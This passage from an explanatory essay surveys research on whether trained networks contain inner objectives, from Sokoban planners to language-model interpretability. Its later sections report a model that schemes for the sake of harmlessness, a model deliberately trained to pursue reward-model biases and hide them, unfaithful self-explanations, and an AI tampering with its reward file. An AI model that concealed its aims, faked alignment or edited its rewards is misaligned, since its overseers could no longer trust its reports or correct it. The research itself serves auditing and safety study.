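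Suppose the one-in-a-billion plan has 30 steps, and the language model proposes the right next step half of the time. (One half to the 30th power is about one in a billion.) A planner that builds the plan step by step can draw 33 suggestions for each step, keep the one with the best score, and continue from there. It draws 990 suggestions in all, about as many as before. The chance that all 33 suggestions for a given step are wrong is about one in 8.6 billion, so the chance of finding the complete plan rises from one in a million to near certainty.

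This works only if correct early steps raise a plan's score before the rest is in place. If the score doesn't rise until the last step, the planner has no basis for keeping the right early ones. The improbability must also be spread over many steps. If 29 steps are obvious and the remaining one comes up once in a billion suggestions, a planner that draws 1,000 suggestions for that step will find it in only one run in a million. The delivery firm's route-finder has neither problem, because it lists every route without favoring any in advance.

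One commenter made a related point about AlphaZero, whose network began by playing random Go moves. Search improved on those moves, training taught the network to imitate the improved moves, and repeating this process led to superhuman play. The commenter concluded that search can take a system arbitrarily far from its initial habits. A defender of the essay had said that agents will do only as much search as they need for good performance. The commenter accepted this, but added that a capable agent will keep searching as long as more search improves its results.

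The hospital planner is a good counterexample to the claim that any search with an explicit objective will pursue that objective coherently. An objective can still dominate a system's behavior if the search builds the system's plans and the score remains accurate for unusual plans. The planner's classifier fails the second requirement, and a stronger search would only reach its flaws sooner. In Go, that requirement is easy to meet because the rules determine who has won. Whether networks ever learn a comparably reliable score for events in the world is an empirical question.

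### Flies and black dots

Belrose and Pope's last objection to realism draws on a reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's attack on the theory of natural selection. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at black dots eats as well as one that aims at flies, so selection cannot favor either. Fodor thought there must still be a fact about whether a frog aims at flies or black dots, and that natural selection couldn't explain it. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who replied that no such precise fact exists. They say that people who worry about misaligned goals repeat Fodor's mistake by supposing that training has to determine a hidden target. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

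The comparison with Fodor is unfair to the 2019 argument. Hubinger and colleagues agreed that selection can't tell the two targets apart, and that was their reason for concern. A network trained in the red-door mazes will still behave in some way when it meets a blue door and a red chair. Likewise, a frog's response to a black pellet would be a fact about the frog, even if selection had never had a chance to influence it. The comparison does show that a network's target may be vague. If the network responds a little to redness and a little to door handles, the question of which is its "real" target may have no answer, and the representation commitment doesn't require one.

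They also give a general argument for reductionism. A goal can't change unless behavior changes in at least one possible situation, and they take this to mean that behavior is more basic than goals. But the same holds for a part inside a machine. Changing what the route-finder minimizes changes its directions in some town, but its directions still depend on the line of code. Wentworth objected that a reductionist could just as well reduce goals to internal mechanisms, and they concede in footnote 12 of their essay that their argument isn't airtight for this reason.

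Commenters asked which situations a system is "likely to encounter". One cited the birth rates of South Korea and China, which had fallen to about 0.78 and 1.0 children per woman. Humans encountered the modern world, and many behave badly in it by the standard of reproductive fitness. When one of the authors replied that the modern world wasn't a relevant situation for evolution, the commenter pointed out that "relevant" and "likely to encounter" mean different things. If "relevant" means "like the training data", the claim is plausible but doesn't cover the cases that worry people.

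Belrose and Pope think reductionism is also more useful in practice, because it lets researchers predict an AI's goals from the behavior in its training data. They acknowledge that the data may illustrate conflicting goals and that nobody knows which will prevail in unfamiliar situations. Wentworth compared their approach to behaviorism, the school of psychology that studied stimuli and responses but ignored the processes between them, and said psychologists had abandoned it for good reasons. One of the two defended behaviorism for AI, since the equations of common training methods directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. But those equations are about actions in training. Training changes these actions by changing the weights, which also determine what the model does everywhere else, so inspecting the weights could reveal something that the training data can't.

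## 2022–2026: what small trained networks turn out to contain

In a network small enough to take apart, researchers can check whether there is an objective inside. Between 2022 and 2026 they examined networks that continue sequences of numbers, find cheese in mazes, play chess, or push boxes around a grid. Four questions help decide how close each one comes to the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer:

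- Does the network compare candidates, such as moves or plans?
- Does it encode a criterion that scores them?
- Does changing the criterion redirect the network's behavior?
- Does the effect hold in situations unlike training?

Researchers have three main ways to find out what a network contains. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict some fact from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units pass to one another as it runs. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the fact, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can use an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and see what the network then does. In *circuit analysis*, they work out from the weights how the network computes one quantity from another.

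### A least-squares problem inside a transformer

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence as separate items, called tokens, and its attention layers let each token draw on earlier ones. The group had previously trained transformers explicitly to solve small fitting problems, but this time trained them only to predict the next token, as developers do with language models.

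The items were vectors, or lists of numbers. In the simplest task, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix W\*, plus some noise. The researchers drew a new random W\* for every sequence, so to do well the network had to infer the matrix from the part of the sequence it had already seen.

They hypothesized that the network does this by fitting a small model of its own. The model has a matrix Φ, a guess at W\*, and the network improves Φ by gradient descent on this loss:

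> L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{t'+1} − Φ s_{t'}‖², summed over t' = 1, …, t − 1

Here s_{t'} is the vector at position t', and L_t is the sum of the squared errors when Φ is used to predict each vector from the one before it. Von Oswald and colleagues call L_t the mesa-objective. The base objective is also a squared prediction error, but it scores the network's weights over all the training sequences, while L_t scores Φ on one sequence with the weights fixed.

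As an example with single numbers, suppose the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2, and Φ starts at 0. The loss is (4² + 2²)/2 = 10, and its slope is −40, so a gradient step of size 0.01 moves Φ to 0.4 and reduces the loss to 0.4. The prediction for the next number is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A second step would raise the prediction to 0.96, and the best possible Φ, 0.5, gives a prediction of 1.

A simplified attention layer can take the first step without ever computing Φ or the loss. It multiplies each earlier number by the current one and uses the result to weight whatever came next:

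> 0.01 × (8 × 2 × 4 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 0.8

Von Oswald and colleagues prove that this works for vectors too, if each token contains both the current vector and the previous one. When they trained single-layer networks of this kind, the networks learned almost exactly the weights given in the proof. In deeper networks built from the same simplified layers, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head (one of the units that make up a layer) with 16, with almost no loss in performance.

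The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. Probes could predict the next vector better from later layers than from earlier ones, as they should if each layer improves the fit. A seven-layer transformer's prediction errors also fell with sequence length almost exactly as those of seven steps of the theoretical algorithm did. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformer, so the tuning doesn't explain the match, but two different computations could still make similar errors.

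They also tested a rival explanation, that the network finds the earlier vectors most similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. This kind of lookup gets worse as the vectors get longer, while least squares barely changes. The lookup also depends on a nonlinear step in standard attention. With long enough vectors, the network worked almost as well when the researchers removed that step from any layer except the first. The first layer does a different job, copying each vector into the token that follows it.

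The network's algorithm also worked on a task it had not been trained on. The researchers gave it pairs of vectors, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where one matrix turns every x into its y. The network's predictions improved as it read more pairs, but they were worse than they could have been because training had led it to treat every vector as a function of the previous one. It therefore also fitted the transitions from each y to the next x, which are meaningless. With three pairs, these make up two of the five transitions it fits. This is a small and harmless case of what Hubinger and colleagues had warned about, an inner objective that suits the training data but fits a new situation badly.

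### Why this is a narrow kind of mesa-objective

L_t scores settings of Φ by how well they fit vectors that have already arrived and assigns no value to anything that happens afterward, so it has little in common with an aim about the world. A system that wanted its predictions to come true might try to make the world more predictable, but these networks take no actions and fit whatever sequence they receive. L_t also doesn't extend past the current sequence, whereas deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends past changes to the network's weights.

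The result also meets the 2019 definition only loosely. Gradient descent improves a single guess rather than comparing several, although Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer when it trains a network. In the example with single numbers, the layer arrives at 0.8 without ever computing the loss. A researcher who knows the theory can recover L_t from the weights, but no separate part of the network holds it. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their networks as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization and say that characterizing it outside their controlled setting needs more work.

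The same research produced a network in which the inner objective really is explicit. If transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a layer that solves the problem outright should do better, so the group designed one. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, made this layer fast enough to train in language models of 140 million to 1 billion parameters. At every token it minimizes

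> L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ζ_{t,t'} ‖v_{t'} − Φ k_{t'}‖² + ½ Tr(Φ Λ Φᵀ)

The layer computes the vectors k and v from each token, ζ reduces the weight of older tokens, and the last term penalizes large entries in Φ. Conjugate gradient, a standard numerical method, finds the best Φ, taking more steps on some sequences than on others. With zero steps, the layer reduces to gated linear attention, an existing design that takes one gradient step per token on a simpler loss and so optimizes only approximately.

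At every size tested, MesaNet predicted held-out text better than several other recurrent designs and a transformer with the same base architecture, though transformers were better at recalling details from earlier in the text. Programmers built the optimizer into MesaNet, so it is not evidence that training produces optimizers unaided. MesaNet contains an explicit objective function and a solver in layer after layer, but this gives no more reason to suspect it of wanting something than to suspect any other language model of its size.

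### A maze agent with a target

The maze experiment concerns a target in the network's surroundings. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of an agent that the CoinRun researchers had trained. (Alex Turner, who had compared reward to a chisel, was a co-author.) The agent has 3.5 million parameters, sees each maze as an image, and can move in four directions or stay put. In training it earned 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which also ended the episode.

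The CoinRun researchers had trained 15 of these networks, each on 100,000 generated mazes. For network number n, they placed the cheese at random in the n × n squares at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5, for which the cheese was always in the same 4 percent of the full 25 × 25 grid. An agent that headed for the top right corner and looked for cheese only once it got there would have done well, so the training mazes, like the red doors, leave the agent's target ambiguous.

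Editing a few of the network's activations shifts the agent's route. This shows that the activations encode something about where the agent should go and that the network uses it, which behavior alone could not show. The result supports the representation and use commitments, at least in a weak form where the network represents a place rather than a function that scores outcomes.

Redirecting the agent with an edit doesn't support the search commitment, because the same kind of edit would redirect the imaginary reactive network that turns toward red. To show search, someone would have to find representations of routes, preferably more than one, inside the network before the agent takes a route.

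### Chess moves before they happen

One of the 2019 authors had suggested that AlphaZero's network might do some searching internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for something similar in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied its policy network, which takes a position and rates the possible moves. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token, so they could examine what it computes at each square.

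They chose tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that are difficult to judge without thinking ahead. In these positions they found three kinds of evidence:

- Changing the activations on the squares where later moves in the line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's output.
- Some attention heads moved information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones, and others moved it in the opposite direction.
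- A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

The network therefore represents moves it has not yet made, and these representations affect the move it picks now. But the puzzles were the positions where look-ahead was most likely, so the 92 percent is not an estimate for ordinary play. Following one forced line also falls short of search, which compares candidate moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, which is closer to search. How much it looks ahead varies widely between positions.

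But look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails on these puzzles or works and is then overridden. The paper's subtitle attributes the result to learned priors that override look-ahead. This weakens the use commitment, because someone who relied on the look-ahead mechanism would predict the wrong move. Similarly, the TreeQN agent often didn't take the actions that its built-in tree scored highest.

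None of these studies isolates an objective. Leela's network has to favor winning lines over losing ones, but it could do this with a function that scores positions or with thousands of learned patterns that each favor certain continuations. The look-ahead findings don't identify anything in the network that a researcher could replace the way a programmer can replace Stockfish's scoring function.

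### Where a Sokoban agent keeps its plan

The strongest case so far for a learned planner comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban very well. It is "model-free", meaning its programmers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers with one entry per square of the board. The most studied version updates all three layers three times before every move.

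The DRC behaves as if it plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training encourages this. They also found a representation of its plan that affects its actions and predicts them about 50 steps ahead.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a DRC on 250 million moves, then trained two probes for every square. One predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does. The other predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The smallest probes had 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle by themselves. Control probes trained on the board instead of the network's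 activations did far worse.

The predictions for a whole board, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over successive updates, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the first path ran through a corridor where the agent couldn't get behind the box to push it, and a longer path then replaced the first. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, though the researchers picked the examples by eye.

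Extra time improved the plans. In one set of levels, a tempting first push blocks a corridor that the agent must enter later. The agent could solve at least half of these levels right away when the corridor was two squares long, but it had to stand still for three steps first when the corridor was 14 squares long. This would be expected if the plan grows backward from the far end of the corridor, since it would take longer to reach the entrance of a longer one.

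Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the activations, marking the short route as "never" and pointing the agent down the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

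| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors varied widely, so the result for boxes in the first layer is not very impressive. In the last layer, the difference is hard to explain unless the agent follows the plan.

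### How the network builds the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a DRC trained on 2 billion moves and found that they could read its plan without probes. In 59 of the 96 channels, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction. Some of these path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others store moves further off.

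To test this, they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, and the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair because there are more path channels, so they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3 percent.

Some of the network's weights start a short path at each box and each target, and others extend it one square at a time, in a straight line if possible. Walls put negative numbers at the end of a path. These spread back along the path and erase it, so that a different one can replace it. Forcing the negative numbers to be positive prevented the erasure in 85 percent of the cases tested in the long-term channels and 49 percent in the short-term ones. In one level, the network even planned to push a box through a wall.

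If two paths lead from the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but soon only one remained. After the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. The DRC therefore compares candidates, but the delivery firm's route-finder compares complete routes, while the DRC builds pieces of several routes at once and the pieces compete wherever they conflict.

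Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points. All four developed path channels and weights that extend paths, and most showed the same suppression pattern, which had appeared in the original network after 19 million of the 2 billion moves. The replication makes it unlikely that the planner was a fluke, but all five networks have the same design, with a memory shaped like the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and preliminary results from a version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

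### Whether anything encodes "boxes on targets"

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their work settles whether there are mesa-optimizers that act in an environment. They say the DRC has an internal planning process and a learned value function, which measures how good an action is in a given situation. In their account, the values in the path channels serve as this function. Targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network selects the path with the higher values.

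These values differ from the base objective. In training, the agent earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and lost 1 for removing it. It earned 10 for finishing the level and lost 0.1 on every move. An agent that never pushes a box off a target therefore earns

> 4 × 1 + 10 − 0.1 × (number of moves)

or 10 points for a solution of 40 moves and 8 for one of 60. The reward favors short solutions, but the path channels don't record a path's length. Short paths usually win because all paths grow at about the same speed and a short one connects sooner.

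Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network chooses the shorter path, which the reward favors, or the path that connects first. They started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares left to fill, and it chose the longer path. When they left three squares to fill in the long path and two in the short one, it chose the short path. The network thus selects whichever path connects first and most strongly, which in ordinary levels is nearly always the path the reward favors. They call this difference benign, but it is a measured gap between the training criterion and the criterion the trained network uses. In 2019, such a gap was only a theoretical possibility.

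The closest thing the researchers found to a representation of "boxes on targets" is a group of eight channels that mostly mark the target squares. Together with weights that start and stop paths at each target, these channels make the planner connect boxes to targets. The network therefore contains the aim as a set of locations and a way of building paths. The researchers did not identify a part that scores possible arrangements of boxes by how many are on targets.

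Bush and colleagues reach a similar view by examining the network's plans. They suggest, with "goal" in quotation marks, that the network evaluates possible actions by whether they form a feasible route for pushing a box to a target. Their best evidence comes from levels with no agent on the board, where nobody could push a box or earn any reward. The network still formed paths from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels it later lost the plan, and they can't explain why. This shows that boxes and targets are enough to trigger the planner, but not that the network has a criterion separate from the planner, since "extend paths until they meet" also describes the result.

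The interventions don't answer this question either, because they change the plan but not the objective. An agent that takes the long route still puts every box on a target. A more direct test would be to mark an empty square as a target inside the network and see whether the agent pushes a box there. The target channels were among the 37 that the researchers erased. They could still be important despite the drop of only 10.5 percent, because the network receives the board as input at every step and can mark the targets again.

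The DRC has a mesa-objective if the term means "whatever criterion" a system uses to select among options, and researchers know roughly what that criterion is. A stricter reading requires an explicit function that someone could replace, and researchers have not shown that the DRC has one. The separation commitment looks doubtful here, because the same weights implement both the rules of movement and the preference for short, straight paths.

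### New boards and the same aim

The DRC's planning survives many changes to the board. Bush and colleagues found that the network still forms plans with five or six boxes instead of four. If a wall appears across a planned route, the network finds another route. If a wall disappears and opens a shorter route, it sometimes switches to that route and sometimes keeps to the original one.

The network fails on much larger boards. According to the circuit analysis, this is because the values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, and the network had only ever needed short paths. It solved one of Taufeeque and colleagues' test levels at 20 × 20 squares but failed at 30 × 30. Multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve the level at up to 40 × 40, though with a larger factor the plan could get stuck in a loop. The success of this repair is good evidence for the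 explanation behind it, but the explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes its plan needlessly.

These tests vary the size and layout of the board but keep the aim the same, so they measure how well the planning generalizes, not which objective the network has. For example, targets appear in the network's input as red squares. If every red square in a level is a target, that level can't show whether the network's objective is "boxes on targets" or "boxes on red".

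The table applies the four questions to the networks whose algorithms came from training. MesaNet isn't in it, since programmers built its optimizer.

| Network | Compares candidates? | Encodes a criterion? | Does changing it redirect behavior? | Holds in new situations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer fitting a sequence | Improves one guess | Squared error, implicit in the weights | Untested; simplified weights reproduce its output | Yes, with some spurious fitting |
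| Maze agent | Not shown | A target location, but no scoring function | Yes, when researchers edit a few activations | Unclear; the cheese was always near one corner in training |
| Leela's policy network | Some evidence of several lines | None isolated | Untested; edits to future moves affect its choice | Depends on the position, and other tendencies can override it |
| DRC in Sokoban | Yes, competing paths | Target squares and rules for connecting them | Untested; edits to the plan do redirect it | More boxes and moved walls; larger boards up to a point |

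In the maze agent, researchers could move the target but did not find a search. In the DRC trained on Sokoban, they found something very like a search, but they changed its plans rather than its target. Doing both in one network would mean changing the planner's target and observing it form a new plan to reach it.

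## 2025–2026: objectives in language models

Researchers trained each of the Sokoban and maze networks on one reward function, and whatever aims those networks had were in their weights. Developers train language models on several criteria in turn. The models also follow instructions, write out plans and speak as characters, so an aim could be in the text or belong to a character.

### Three criteria in turn

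A language model has a different base objective at each stage of its training. The first is accuracy in predicting text. The second is the score from a reward model, another network that developers train to predict people's judgments of the model's answers. The third is success on tasks whose results a program can check.

Suppose the delivery firm trains a language model in three stages to give its drivers directions. The first stage is text prediction on old dispatch records, which favors the market because most of the records send vans to the station that way. In the second, drivers rate the answers, and they like short, confident ones, whichever road they name. In the third, the model is trained on simulated trips, where the bridge route earns more reward because it saves a minute. If the finished model still names the market, it fits the first objective, may do well on the second and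 fails the third. Calling it "pseudo-aligned" is therefore uninformative unless the stage is specified.

Adding up the criteria doesn't settle the matter, because the stages interact. Preference training often includes a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model:

> maximize E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), which gives π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the pretrained model gives to an answer y, π(y) is its probability after further training, r is the reward, KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model names the market 70 percent of the time and the bridge 30 percent, the reward is 1 for the bridge and 0 for the market, and β is 0.5. Further training multiplies the weight of the bridge by e², or about 7.4, and the model that maximizes the whole expression names the bridge 76 percent of the time. Whether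 the other 24 percent counts as a failure depends on whether the base objective is taken to be r alone or the whole expression.

The same arithmetic describes Bayesian updating, in which evidence reweights prior probabilities. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from late 2025, uses this as a rough analogy for training in general. It notes that pretraining still strongly influences current models' behavior after reinforcement learning. Many models probably don't learn to cheat in ways that would have earned more reward, because they never try them during training.

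The essay also points out that gradient descent isn't the only process that selects models. Developers test a model before release and change its training if they dislike the results. They can, for example, credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wanted only reward would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train this tendency out. Developers' reactions to test results are therefore part of the criterion that selects released models, and nobody has written that criterion down as a function. The old comparison with evolution fits this process better than it fits a single loss function.

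Because training happens in stages, a model might also deceive its developers to protect an aim they gave it. According to the essay, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes, but does so in some contexts for the sake of animal welfare and in others for the sake of long-run harmlessness. Anthropic wanted its models to be harmless. A model that pretends to agree with new training in order to stay harmless is deceptively aligned with respect to the new base objective, even though an earlier stage of training rewarded the objective it is protecting.

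### In the weights, in the text or in a character

Suppose a user asks a language model for the cheapest way to the station. The model writes out three routes, adds up the tolls on each and recommends the one with the lowest total. The candidates, the scores and the choice are all visible in the text, and changing "cheapest" to "quietest" in the prompt makes the model compare routes by noise instead. If the text counts as part of the system, the system meets the 2019 definition more clearly than the Sokoban network does.

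But the weights contain something like a tendency to adopt whatever aim the prompt supplies, not this particular objective. Wentworth imagined something similar, a search with a replaceable target. The 2019 argument about deception depends on an objective that lasts through changes to the weights, and "cheapest" is gone when the conversation ends. The tendency to follow prompts does last. It would be a mesa-objective only if the network scored its options by something like "do what the prompt asks", and a network can follow instructions without doing that.

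A model may also write down an aim of its own before it acts, but that aim may not be the one that guides it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum in one set of steps and worked out the last digit in another. When asked how it had done this, it described the standard method of carrying the one. In another case, a user suggested an answer to a mathematical problem, and the model wrote out reasoning that ended at that answer. The text read like an attempt to solve the problem, but the suggested answer explains the steps better. Researchers therefore need to test a written aim as they would any other encoded aim, by changing it and seeing whether the behavior changes to match.

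A third possibility is that the represented objectives belong to the characters a model writes. To continue a novel about a miser, a model needs to encode what the miser wants, and this affects what it writes for him. If it also compares the miser's options before writing his plan, it contains a search guided by a represented objective. But that objective is the miser's and may be replaced when the model writes a different character, so the network as a whole would have no single mesa-objective.

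Developers train a chat model to portray one character, the Assistant, in nearly all its conversations. While the model stays in character, it makes little difference whether we attribute an aim to the character or to the network. The distinction matters when something takes the model out of character, or when further training changes the character but not the network's other abilities.

| Where the aim is | How long it lasts | Does it meet the 2019 definition? |
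|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Until training changes it | Yes, if a search uses it to score candidates |
| In a prompt or written reasoning | As long as the model can read the text | Only if the text counts as part of the system |
| In a character | While the model portrays the character | Possibly for the character, but not for the whole network |

### A rhyme before its line

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They built a more readable substitute for part of the network, using 30 million *features*, many of which respond to a recognizable concept such as rabbits or Texas. They traced how the features affect one another to form hypotheses about the original network, then tested these hypotheses by suppressing or adding features in it.

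Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, and features for the rhyming sound had activated them. The researchers had instead expected the model to improvise until the last word and then find a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". The planned word also affected earlier words in the line, for instance by making "like" more probable, because "like a" leads naturally to an animal.

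They then added the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70 percent of cases the next line ended with that word, and the model changed the rest of the line to fit. In a poem whose first line ended in "light", "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it is grammatical and leads up to "green".

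This experiment changes a target and shows, on a very small scale, that the model finds a new way to reach it, which the Sokoban experiments did not do. It supports the representation and use commitments, and having two candidate words active at once is a step toward search. But the researchers did not find a part of the model that scores "rabbit" against "habit". The target also lasts for only one line and serves a criterion (rhyme and make sense) that comes from the request. The target is a mesa-objective only in the loosest sense, where any criterion for selecting outputs is enough.

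This kind of planning isn't universal. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of openly available models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) at more than ten sizes. A simple probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line boundary in all three families, and it did so better in larger models. But swapping activations between runs showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on this information. The probe alone would have suggested that all three families plan their rhymes in the same way.

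### A model trained to please its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to have an objective that it would conceal, whereas the planned rhyme was a harmless aim that nobody intended. The training data included invented documents about a study of biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training, first on examples and then with rewards, taught the model to act on some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. When asked about its motives, the model kept them secret. Lindsey and colleagues summarize the paper and follow up on it.

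The evidence for a general objective came from biases that the researchers did not train the model to act on. According to the documents, for example, reward models like a poem to end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model wrote such verses more often as training on the other biases went on. It also became more likely to act on new biases that the researchers described in the prompt. Separate habits for the trained biases would not explain these results, so the researchers concluded that the model was following a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

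This is stronger evidence than a single misplaced coin, because only the documents connected the trained behaviors with the untrained ones. But the model would also add the extra verses if it had only learned that the Assistant does the things described in those documents, without aiming to earn a grader's approval.

Lindsey and colleagues then found a feature inside the model that, in ordinary text, responded almost only to mentions of the invented study or the biases it described. When they gave the model 100 short questions or statements formatted as a conversation with the Assistant, the feature was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. Several related features behaved similarly. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model had absorbed the biases into the Assistant character.

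Suppressing these features changed what the model wrote:

| Behavior | Did training reward it? | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Ends a list of law schools with advice to call the emergency services | No | 42% | 6% |
| Ends the same list with advice to vote | Yes, in political discussions | 56% | 0% |
| Names the best ingredient for soup | Yes, for chocolate | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

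In the soup case, most of the push toward "chocolate" came from paths that didn't involve the bias features. Training had apparently built a direct tendency to mention chocolate wherever there was a recipe, alongside the more general mechanism. An observer who saw only the answer couldn't tell how much each contributed.

A single represented theme affects several kinds of behavior, including some that training never rewarded. This supports the commitments to representation, use and a modest degree of coherence, but not the commitment to search. In the paths that the researchers traced, the bias features combine with a cue, such as a poem or a question about law, to promote a behavior. Nobody showed the model drafting several answers and comparing how a reward model would score them. The model could be a reactive network with one switch shared among many reactions. Because the researchers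 created this objective on purpose, the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training produces one.

The base–mesa distinction also fits this case awkwardly. Where training rewarded a bias, the goal of pleasing the grader agrees with the base objective. If a company had trained a model this way by accident, using a reward model with these faults, the result would count as an outer alignment failure in the 2019 vocabulary, because the company's criterion was wrong.

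### Words a model is ready to use

Wes Gurnee and colleagues took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They looked for concepts that a model is disposed to mention, whether or not it ever does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer:

> J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

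Here h_ℓ,t is the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is those of the last layer at the same token or a later one. Averaging over positions in a thousand prompts separates a general readiness to mention something from its use in a particular sentence. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's last step for turning activations into words gives a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked a model to count to five and introspect, the list contained "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the reply.

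The paper is mainly about reasoning, but some of its results bear on objectives. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In another, disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These words are useful warnings for an auditor, but they don't identify an objective, since the lens might well also show "secretly" in a model writing a spy novel.

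In a training experiment, the researchers taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior also improved when nobody interrupted, although they hadn't trained it on those cases. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its lens readings, and removing these new representations largely undid the improvement. So the model had encoded the principles in a way that influenced its behavior. However, the principles may work as constraints or reminders, and the model could have improved without running a search that scores outcomes by how honest they are.

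The lens may miss some hidden aims. It covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses in a single token, although the paper describes extensions to longer phrases. Most of a model's processing also takes place outside the representations that the lens picks out. In the paper's experiments, a model with those representations suppressed could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Parts of a scheme that requires such reasoning should therefore show up in the lens, but a habit that happens to serve the same end might not.

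### Goals in recent arguments

Meanwhile, several writers were using looser ideas of a goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI as a combination of "cognitive patterns", which gain influence when the behavior they cause leads training to strengthen them. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some result, which can be as small as a closing bracket in a line of code. The essay models only the AI's inputs and outputs and makes no claim about "motivation"-shaped mechanisms inside, so it drops the structure, search and representation commitments. It keeps a form of the use commitment, because a pattern's influence depends on how much the AI's actions would change without it.

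The essay replaces the base–mesa split with the question of whether pursuing a result would cause an AI to be selected. The answer can depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the file that records its rewards. If passing tests is its best way to raise the number, training strengthens this motivation. If the AI can edit the file without affecting the reward that training uses, training doesn't strengthen the motivation.

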